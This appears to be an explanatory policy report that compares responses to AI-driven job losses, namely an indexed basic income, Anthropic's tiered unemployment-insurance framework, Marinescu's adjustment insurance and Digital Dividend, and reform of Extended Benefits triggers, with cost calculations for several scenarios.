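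In the extreme scenario for 2030, non-labor income is 81 percent above its path without AI, so a payment that would otherwise have been $100 a month is $181. Paying this to about 340 million people costs roughly $740 billion a year, or 1.7 percent of the $44.4 trillion GDP that Brown reports for that scenario. The 81 percent figure includes income used to replace worn-out machines, which national income, strictly defined, excludes. Without that income in the calculation, the payment would be close to $200 a month and still cost under 2 percent of GDP.

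The payment grows in proportion to non-labor income, so it costs about 3 percent of that income in every scenario. A tax that collected 3 percent of non-labor income would therefore cover the payment as it grew, as long as the population did not change.

Whether the payment could replace a wage depends almost entirely on its starting amount. To match a UI benefit of $450 a week in the extreme scenario, it would have to start at about $1,075 a month. That would cost 13 percent of GDP without AI and 18 percent in the extreme scenario. The 18 percent is twice the transfer needed to make up the cognitive workers' loss, because most of the money would go to other people. A smaller payment would adjust just as automatically, but $181 a month is about 4 percent of the lost wages of a worker who earned $1,000 a week.

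### What the index measures

The index tracks capital owners' gains, which can differ widely from workers' losses. The last row of the table below shows the case that leaves little room for compensation.

| In 2030 | Total labor income, relative to no AI | A $100 payment becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | +0.6% | $103 |
| Substantial scenario | +1.4% | $119 |
| Extreme scenario | +0.5% | $181 |
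| Small productivity gain, heavy replacement | −7.2% | $129 |

Workers as a group lose income only in the last case, yet the payment rises much less there than in the extreme scenario. Over a longer period, too, the payment can rise without a fall in total labor income. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, calculates that if AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent a year for ten years, labor's share can fall from 60 to about 45 percent without reducing total labor income. The indexed payment would still rise by about 84 percent. That increase might be desirable, because some workers would have lost a great deal, but the index doesn't measure how many.

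The basic income does work in the flexible-wage version of the extreme scenario, where unemployment insurance would pay out little because few people lose their jobs. Korinek and colleagues find that GDP there is 36.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, while the average wage is only 1.6 percent higher. Non-labor income would be almost 90 percent higher, so the payment would rise sharply.

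Profits usually fall in an ordinary recession, so the indexed payments would shrink just as people were losing their jobs. If non-labor income fell by 10 percent, a $100 payment would drop to $90. Korinek and Juelfs designed the rule for a lasting fall in the demand for labor and do not discuss this problem. The government could promise never to cut the payment, which would require borrowing in a recession, or base it on average non-labor income over several years, which would make payments respond more slowly to AI.

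### Taxes and investment

Korinek and Juelfs describe their planner's world as Panglossian and accept that a real government has less information and must raise taxes. A UBI does not discourage work in the way an income-tested benefit does, but the tax that pays for it may discourage investment. The basic model takes non-labor income as given, but Charoenwong pointed out that it depends on how many machines investors build, which an expected tax can reduce. The model is static, so it cannot show how large this effect would be. A consumption tax, which Korinek later favored with Lockwood, would avoid much of it.

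Charoenwong also objected that a UBI beats targeted support only "by power of assumption", because the model assumes that AI hurts nearly everyone. The objection is fair, but Korinek and Juelfs recommend a large UBI only if AI does hurt nearly everyone, which does not happen in any of the scenarios for 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations rise by a third, so sending an electrician the same check as an unemployed paralegal would be a poor use of limited money.

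### Would a basic income slow down automation?

A UBI would help people who lose their jobs, but it might not affect how many jobs firms eliminate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model N identical firms that sell to workers. Automating a task saves a firm s. The worker it lays off then spends less, which costs all the firms together ℓ in lost sales, but the firm that automated bears only 1/N of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate, and k measures how fast the difficulty rises. Each firm then automates this fraction of its tasks:

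(s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

The firms' combined profits would be highest at a lower fraction:

(s − ℓ) ÷ k

The lost sales, ℓ, depend on the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products and the share of lost pay that other income replaces. In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the products, and new jobs or transfers replace 30 percent of lost pay. With a wage of 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. If k is 1 and there are very many firms, they automate 70 percent of tasks, although 35 percent would maximize their combined profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that workers and firms would both be better off with less automation.

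A UBI adds the same amount to sales however much a firm automates, so it drops out of both formulas. It supports demand and living standards, but firms still automate 70 percent of tasks. It may also attract new firms by making the market more profitable, and each firm would then bear a smaller share of the sales lost through its own automation.

Transfers aimed at displaced workers reduce the excess by making layoffs less harmful. If they replaced 60 percent of lost pay instead of 30, ℓ would fall to 0.2, the best level of automation would rise to 50 percent, and the excess would shrink from 35 percentage points to 20. Firms would still automate 70 percent of tasks, because the transfers don't make layoffs less profitable. In the model, only a tax on each automated task lowers automation to the best level.

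Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their result does not apply to every UBI. An indexed payment rises and falls with profits, so it resembles profit sharing with workers, another policy they study. Profit sharing narrows the excess but normally cannot remove it, and a payment worth 3 percent of non-labor income would make very little difference. Their basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. The problem shrinks as owners or foreign customers make up more of the lost sales.

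### Keeping the index in place

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, agree that a UBI needs an index, because a fixed payment would become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. In the extreme scenario, a $100 payment would become $132 if it followed GDP, or $181 if it followed non-labor income. Growiec and colleagues expect that if AI could do all essential work, almost all income would eventually go to owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. To keep reducing inequality, a UBI would then have to follow capital income and be funded by taxes on capital. They think a tax on the use of AI software would be a poor long-run source of revenue, because software is easy to copy and its share of income would shrink.

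If a country mostly used foreign AI, much of the profit would go abroad, where its government could not easily tax it. Korinek and Juelfs would ideally pay the basic income to everyone in the world. They calculated in 2022 that $100 a year for every person on Earth would cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies had earned the year before. But they concede that no institution can currently raise such revenue across borders.

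Even within one country, the legislature can change an automatic rule. Growiec and colleagues point out that owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their own income. In the extreme scenario, holding the payment at $100 would save taxpayers about $330 billion a year.

Growiec and colleagues see an advantage in universal basic capital, which gives everyone a claim on the income from capital. That income grows with the capital stock, so there is no separate index for lobbyists to weaken. People could not sell their claims, because ownership might otherwise become concentrated again. Korinek and Juelfs discuss a similar idea from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which large companies give shares to a public fund that pays all citizens every year. The fund would pay little until it had built up its holdings, and its dividends, like the indexed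 UBI, would probably fall in a recession.

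## Unemployment benefits that expand automatically: the Anthropic and Marinescu plans

A basic income indexed to capital owners' gains sends most of its money to people who have not lost a job. Unemployment insurance (UI) that expands as joblessness rises costs far less. In the extreme scenario, about 20 million Americans would be out of work at the start of 2030. Paying each of them $450 a week for a year would cost roughly 1 percent of GDP, compared with 18 percent for a basic income that paid the same amount per person.

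Anthropic (2026) made expanded unemployment insurance a central part of its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June. The framework draws on Korinek's work with Stiglitz on steering technology and with Lockwood on taxes. Anthropic sells AI, so it would benefit if a better safety net made people more willing to accept rapid adoption, and it would lose money if Congress paid for that safety net by taxing AI.

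### Anthropic's three tiers

The framework assigns policies to three levels of unemployment. At about 5 percent, the labor market looks normal, although workers may be changing jobs faster than they can adapt. Anthropic would start by giving more Americans investment accounts, possibly funded in part with shares in AI companies. The accounts need years to grow, so Anthropic concedes that they would not cushion early layoffs. It would also introduce wage insurance, ease occupational licensing and give tax credits to firms that retrain workers for different roles.

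At about 10 percent, an automatic trigger, the same in every state, would make UI last longer. Monthly payments for basic needs would go to people who had used up their benefits and to new entrants who had searched for work for some time without success. Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives that slow displacement, as long as they covered every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

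The top tier would begin when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Benefits would last even longer, wage insurance would become more generous, and relief for basic needs would reach people with too little work. Anthropic lists a universal basic income and public funds that own AI investments among the possible next steps, but does not yet advocate any of them.

As extensions lengthen, Anthropic would also move benefits from a share of past pay toward a common floor. If UI replaces 45 percent of pay, a worker who earned $1,000 a week gets $450 and one who earned $600 gets $270. Paying both $360 would cost the same. Just after a layoff, linking benefits to past pay helps people keep paying a rent or mortgage they took on when they earned more. Anthropic argues that after several years, paying former high earners more is hard to justify on grounds of fairness or cost. A floor would also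 make it easier to move to a universal payment. The drawback is that $360 may come close to what the lower-paid worker could earn in a new job.

Anthropic gives neither the number of extra weeks nor the size of the floor, so legislators would still have to write the actual rule.

### Why Extended Benefits start late and can stop early

The United States already extends UI automatically through the Extended Benefits program, which Congress created in 1970 to add 13 to 20 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment. According to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington research group Equitable Growth, flawed triggers have left the program with a very limited role in recessions. Congress has had to pass temporary expansions nine times.

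The basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people drawing regular UI as a share of the jobs UI covers. The rate must average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and be at least 20 percent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. It excludes people whose regular benefits have run out and unemployed people who never apply. Almost three quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified did not apply in 2022, according to the government count that Equitable Growth cites. In the extreme scenario, 11.9 percent of workers are unemployed, but if only a third of them drew regular UI, the insured rate would be about 4 percent and the extension would not start.

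States can adopt an additional trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, which must reach 6.5 percent and be at least 10 percent higher than in one of the previous two years. But states normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks, which gives them a reason not to adopt the trigger. Workers in neighboring states can therefore face the same unemployment rate but get different benefits.

The comparison with earlier years also causes a problem when the shock is lasting. If unemployment rose to 12 percent and stayed there, it would eventually be no higher than in the previous two years, and the extension would end even though unemployment had not fallen. A trigger suited to AI would have to drop that comparison.

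### Marinescu's two programs

In *Resilient by Design* (2025), Ioana Marinescu, a labor economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes separate programs for temporary and lasting job losses. Her AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. A Digital Dividend, funded by a tax on the digital sector, would pay everyone a small amount of cash, and the payment could grow if jobs became permanently scarce.

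The adjustment insurance follows the US trade program that Dynan and colleagues describe. Under that program's terms, a worker whose pay fell from $1,000 a week to $700 would receive $150 a week for up to two years. Officials would have to decide whether AI caused the layoff. In an interview in the newsletter empiricrafting, Marinescu suggested looking at whether the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the firm has recently invested in it. She accepts that officials would sometimes get this wrong.

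For the dividend, she suggested a very small sales tax on digital companies. The government would invest the revenue in a fund and pay out the returns. She wants to start early because people may be more willing to share gains before they know who will win. Korinek and Stiglitz make a similar argument about insurance. But the fund would take a long time to pay a substantial dividend. At a return of 4 percent, paying 340 million people $100 a month would require a fund of about $10 trillion. If the shock came within a few years, the government would have to pay out tax revenue directly and raise the tax considerably.

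| | Who qualifies | What causes expansion | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer UI | Laid-off workers eligible for UI | Mainly the unemployment rate | Government, by borrowing in a rapid shock and perhaps through new taxes later |
| Anthropic's basic needs relief | People who have used up UI, and new entrants who cannot find work | Mainly the unemployment rate | As above |
| Marinescu's adjustment insurance | Workers displaced by AI | More workers qualify as AI layoffs rise | Government, if it follows the trade program |
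| Marinescu's Digital Dividend | Everyone | Policymakers scale it up if jobs stay scarce | Digital companies and their customers, then a broader tax base |

Unless a law fixed the formula in advance, expanding the dividend would require a political decision just when, as Marinescu fears, the winners might refuse to share. The plans are also connected, since Anthropic cites her essay and she sits on the company's Economic Advisory Board.

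### What longer benefits did in past slumps

Longer benefits could make people search less hard for work. Anthropic answers this objection with evidence from the Great Recession, when Congress extended UI to as many as 99 weeks. High unemployment triggered the extra weeks, so Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019) had to separate the effect of the benefits from that of the bad economy. They used cases in which the length of benefits changed because of errors in the first estimates of state unemployment, which statisticians later corrected. Some states, for example, got extra weeks only because their first estimate was too high. They found that the extensions raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Hagedorn and colleagues had compared neighboring counties across state borders and found a much larger effect, so economists still disagree about the size.

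Anthropic cites research by Ganong and colleagues, who used bank records to study the weekly unemployment supplements of $600 and later $300 paid during the pandemic. The supplements raised spending a great deal and slowed job finding only slightly. This is good evidence that more generous benefits support demand, but it covers the effect of raising payments, not of extending how long they last.

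The clearest evidence for extra weeks of benefits is what happens when benefits end. Using bank records, Ganong and Noel (2019) found that people's spending fell by about 6 percent when they became unemployed and by about 12 percent when their benefits ran out, even though they could predict when that would happen. Rothstein and Valletta (2017) followed families in a household survey and found that when UI stopped, they lost income equal to about a quarter of their pre-layoff income. Other programs replaced little of the loss, and the share of families in poverty nearly doubled. In the extreme scenario, many displaced workers would run out of benefits about halfway through their job search.

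The evidence on wage insurance is mixed. Hyman and colleagues (2024) compared displaced workers just above and just below age 50, the age at which the US trade program began to offer wage insurance. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and lower UI spending and higher tax revenue covered the cost. In a randomized trial in Canada, workers who found a full-time job within 26 weeks could have 75 percent of their lost earnings replaced for up to two years, but the offer did little to speed up the return to work. Anthropic calls the evidence from Germany discouraging too.

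These results may not carry over to a lasting shock. Marinescu argues that less job search does little harm in a slump because too many applicants are competing for too few vacancies. But in the extreme scenario, demand for workers outside cognitive occupations rises. An analyst who spends an extra six months looking for another analyst job may leave a vacancy elsewhere unfilled, so studies of slumps could understate the harm from longer benefits. Waiting for the old kind of job to return also made more sense in past slumps than it would after a lasting shock.

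If AI lowered demand for labor in almost every occupation, the argument about scarce vacancies would apply again. But there would be no recovery to bring people off benefits, and studies of temporary extensions cannot show what years of support would do. Wage insurance would have a similar problem, because a worker whose new job still paid $300 a week less after two years would lose the $150 payment.

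### Testing the trigger on the extreme scenario

With unemployment at 11.9 percent, the extreme scenario would probably be in Anthropic's middle tier, even though labor's share of income has fallen by 15 points and capital income is 81 percent above its path without AI. The tier depends on which historical peak in unemployment is the threshold for the top tier, which includes new taxes and permanent redistribution. The scenario's rate is above the 1982 monthly peak of 10.8 percent, but below the 14.8 percent reached in April 2020 and the roughly 25 percent of the Great Depression.

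Longer UI, which belongs to the middle tier, would help many of the laid-off workers in this scenario. But it would not help people who keep their jobs at lower pay, and if wages fell fast enough to prevent most layoffs, the framework would stay in its lowest tier. The trigger can also fail to extend benefits when job searches are long. In the substantial scenario, a search lasts slightly longer than the benefits most states pay, but unemployment is only 4.6 percent.

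Anthropic acknowledges that the unemployment rate is not enough and would also watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and labor's share of income, but it doesn't set a trigger value for any of these. Labor's share would be a poor trigger for emergency benefits, because it was already at a record low in mid-2026 without mass displacement, and it can fall while workers' total income rises. It is more useful for deciding when to move taxes away from wages.

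It would probably be better to tie each benefit to its own indicator than to tie them all to the unemployment rate. The employment rate among people aged 25 to 54 would reflect workers who give up looking for work, whom the unemployment rate leaves out. The share of UI recipients who use up their benefits would show more directly whether 26 weeks is long enough. Wage insurance could depend on each worker's loss of pay, with no national trigger.

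### The cost of a late response

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models a feedback loop in which displaced workers spend less, firms' profit margins shrink, and firms replace still more workers with AI to cut costs. Government transfers can interrupt the loop. The paper defines the depth of the resulting crisis, D, as proportional to a gap:

D ∝ max(0, fall in labor share − transfers responding to conditions ℓ years ago)

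If labor's share of GDP falls by 5 percentage points a year and the government replaces the whole loss after a delay, transfers fall short by 2.5 percent of GDP when the delay is six months and by 10 percent when it is two years. Chen assumes that automatic stabilizers take up to half a year to respond and that new transfer programs take one to three years.

In the paper's simulations of rapid AI adoption, labor's share starts at 56 percent. Transfers worth 10 percent of output with a half-year delay keep it above 40 percent, but with transfers of 3 percent and a delay of more than two years, it falls by over 40 percent. These cases differ in both the size of transfers and the delay. When Chen holds the size fixed, the crisis deepens roughly in proportion to the delay.

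That result follows largely from how the model defines a crisis, so it is not independent evidence that delay is harmful. The formula also sets transfers at about 15 percent of GDP in the extreme scenario, even though total labor income in that scenario is no lower than it would be without AI. Chen presents the model as a stress test rather than a forecast. In 2,000 runs with varied assumptions, the typical outcome is benign, but about 14 percent produce a severe shortfall in demand.

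### People and payments the system misses

A fast trigger helps little if state offices cannot send the money. The surge in claims during the pandemic overwhelmed the old computer systems that many states still use to run UI. Anthropic notes that these states took months to set up emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. It wants them to replace the systems before another shock so that they can change benefits quickly and check identities across state lines.

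Equitable Growth's more basic objection is that UI supports people between jobs in a downturn and was not built for structural change, in which whole occupations shrink. UI also requires a work history, usually over about 12 months, and employers fund it through payroll taxes, so it excludes most new entrants and self-employed people. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* puts the number of self-employed at 16.5 million in 2025. New entrants may be especially exposed to AI because a firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, which produces no UI claims.

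Congress temporarily extended unemployment benefits to the self-employed during the pandemic, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose as high as 88 percent. The share still depended heavily on state rules. It was 90 percent in California and 25 percent in Florida. More than a fifth of Florida's claimants used up their benefits in 2020, compared with 6 percent nationally.

Defenders of UI reply that these are reasons to repair it. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes special aid for workers displaced by AI, arguing that nobody knows which jobs will disappear and that a good safety net should help people whatever the cause. Helping people regardless of cause avoids the certification problem in Marinescu's plan. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, draws a similar lesson from the pandemic in *AI Is New. The Challenge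 of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, and warns against waiting for a crisis. Equitable Growth also supports automatic triggers and points to a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people UI doesn't cover. But it doubts that even a reformed UI system could handle a large structural shift.

Others would create new programs. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan (2026) proposes insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts and estimates its cost. Economists at Google DeepMind favor a negative income tax, which gives people with low incomes payments that shrink as they earn more.

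### Triggers in law and in Congress

Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) on October 23. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of UI, change the Extended Benefits triggers and have the federal government pay the full cost of the extra weeks. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The bill also includes a jobseeker's allowance and up to 26 more weeks of support for workers who retrain after technology displaces them. A separate proposal would tax data centers to help pay for aid to workers.

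In the extreme scenario, 52 weeks of benefits would cover most of a 13-month job search. In the substantial scenario, unemployment would never reach the 8.5 percent trigger, but the 26-week minimum would help workers in states such as Florida, where benefits currently last as little as 12 weeks. Ballotpedia's *U.S. senators introduce bill seeking changes to unemployment insurance program* (2023) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have started adding weeks when unemployment passed 6.5 percent.

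The Wyden bill was not law as of late October, and Blake notes that it would have to pass a Republican-controlled committee. Florida and some other states already lengthen regular UI as unemployment rises, but from a short starting duration. The main automatic extension in federal law is still the 1970 program.
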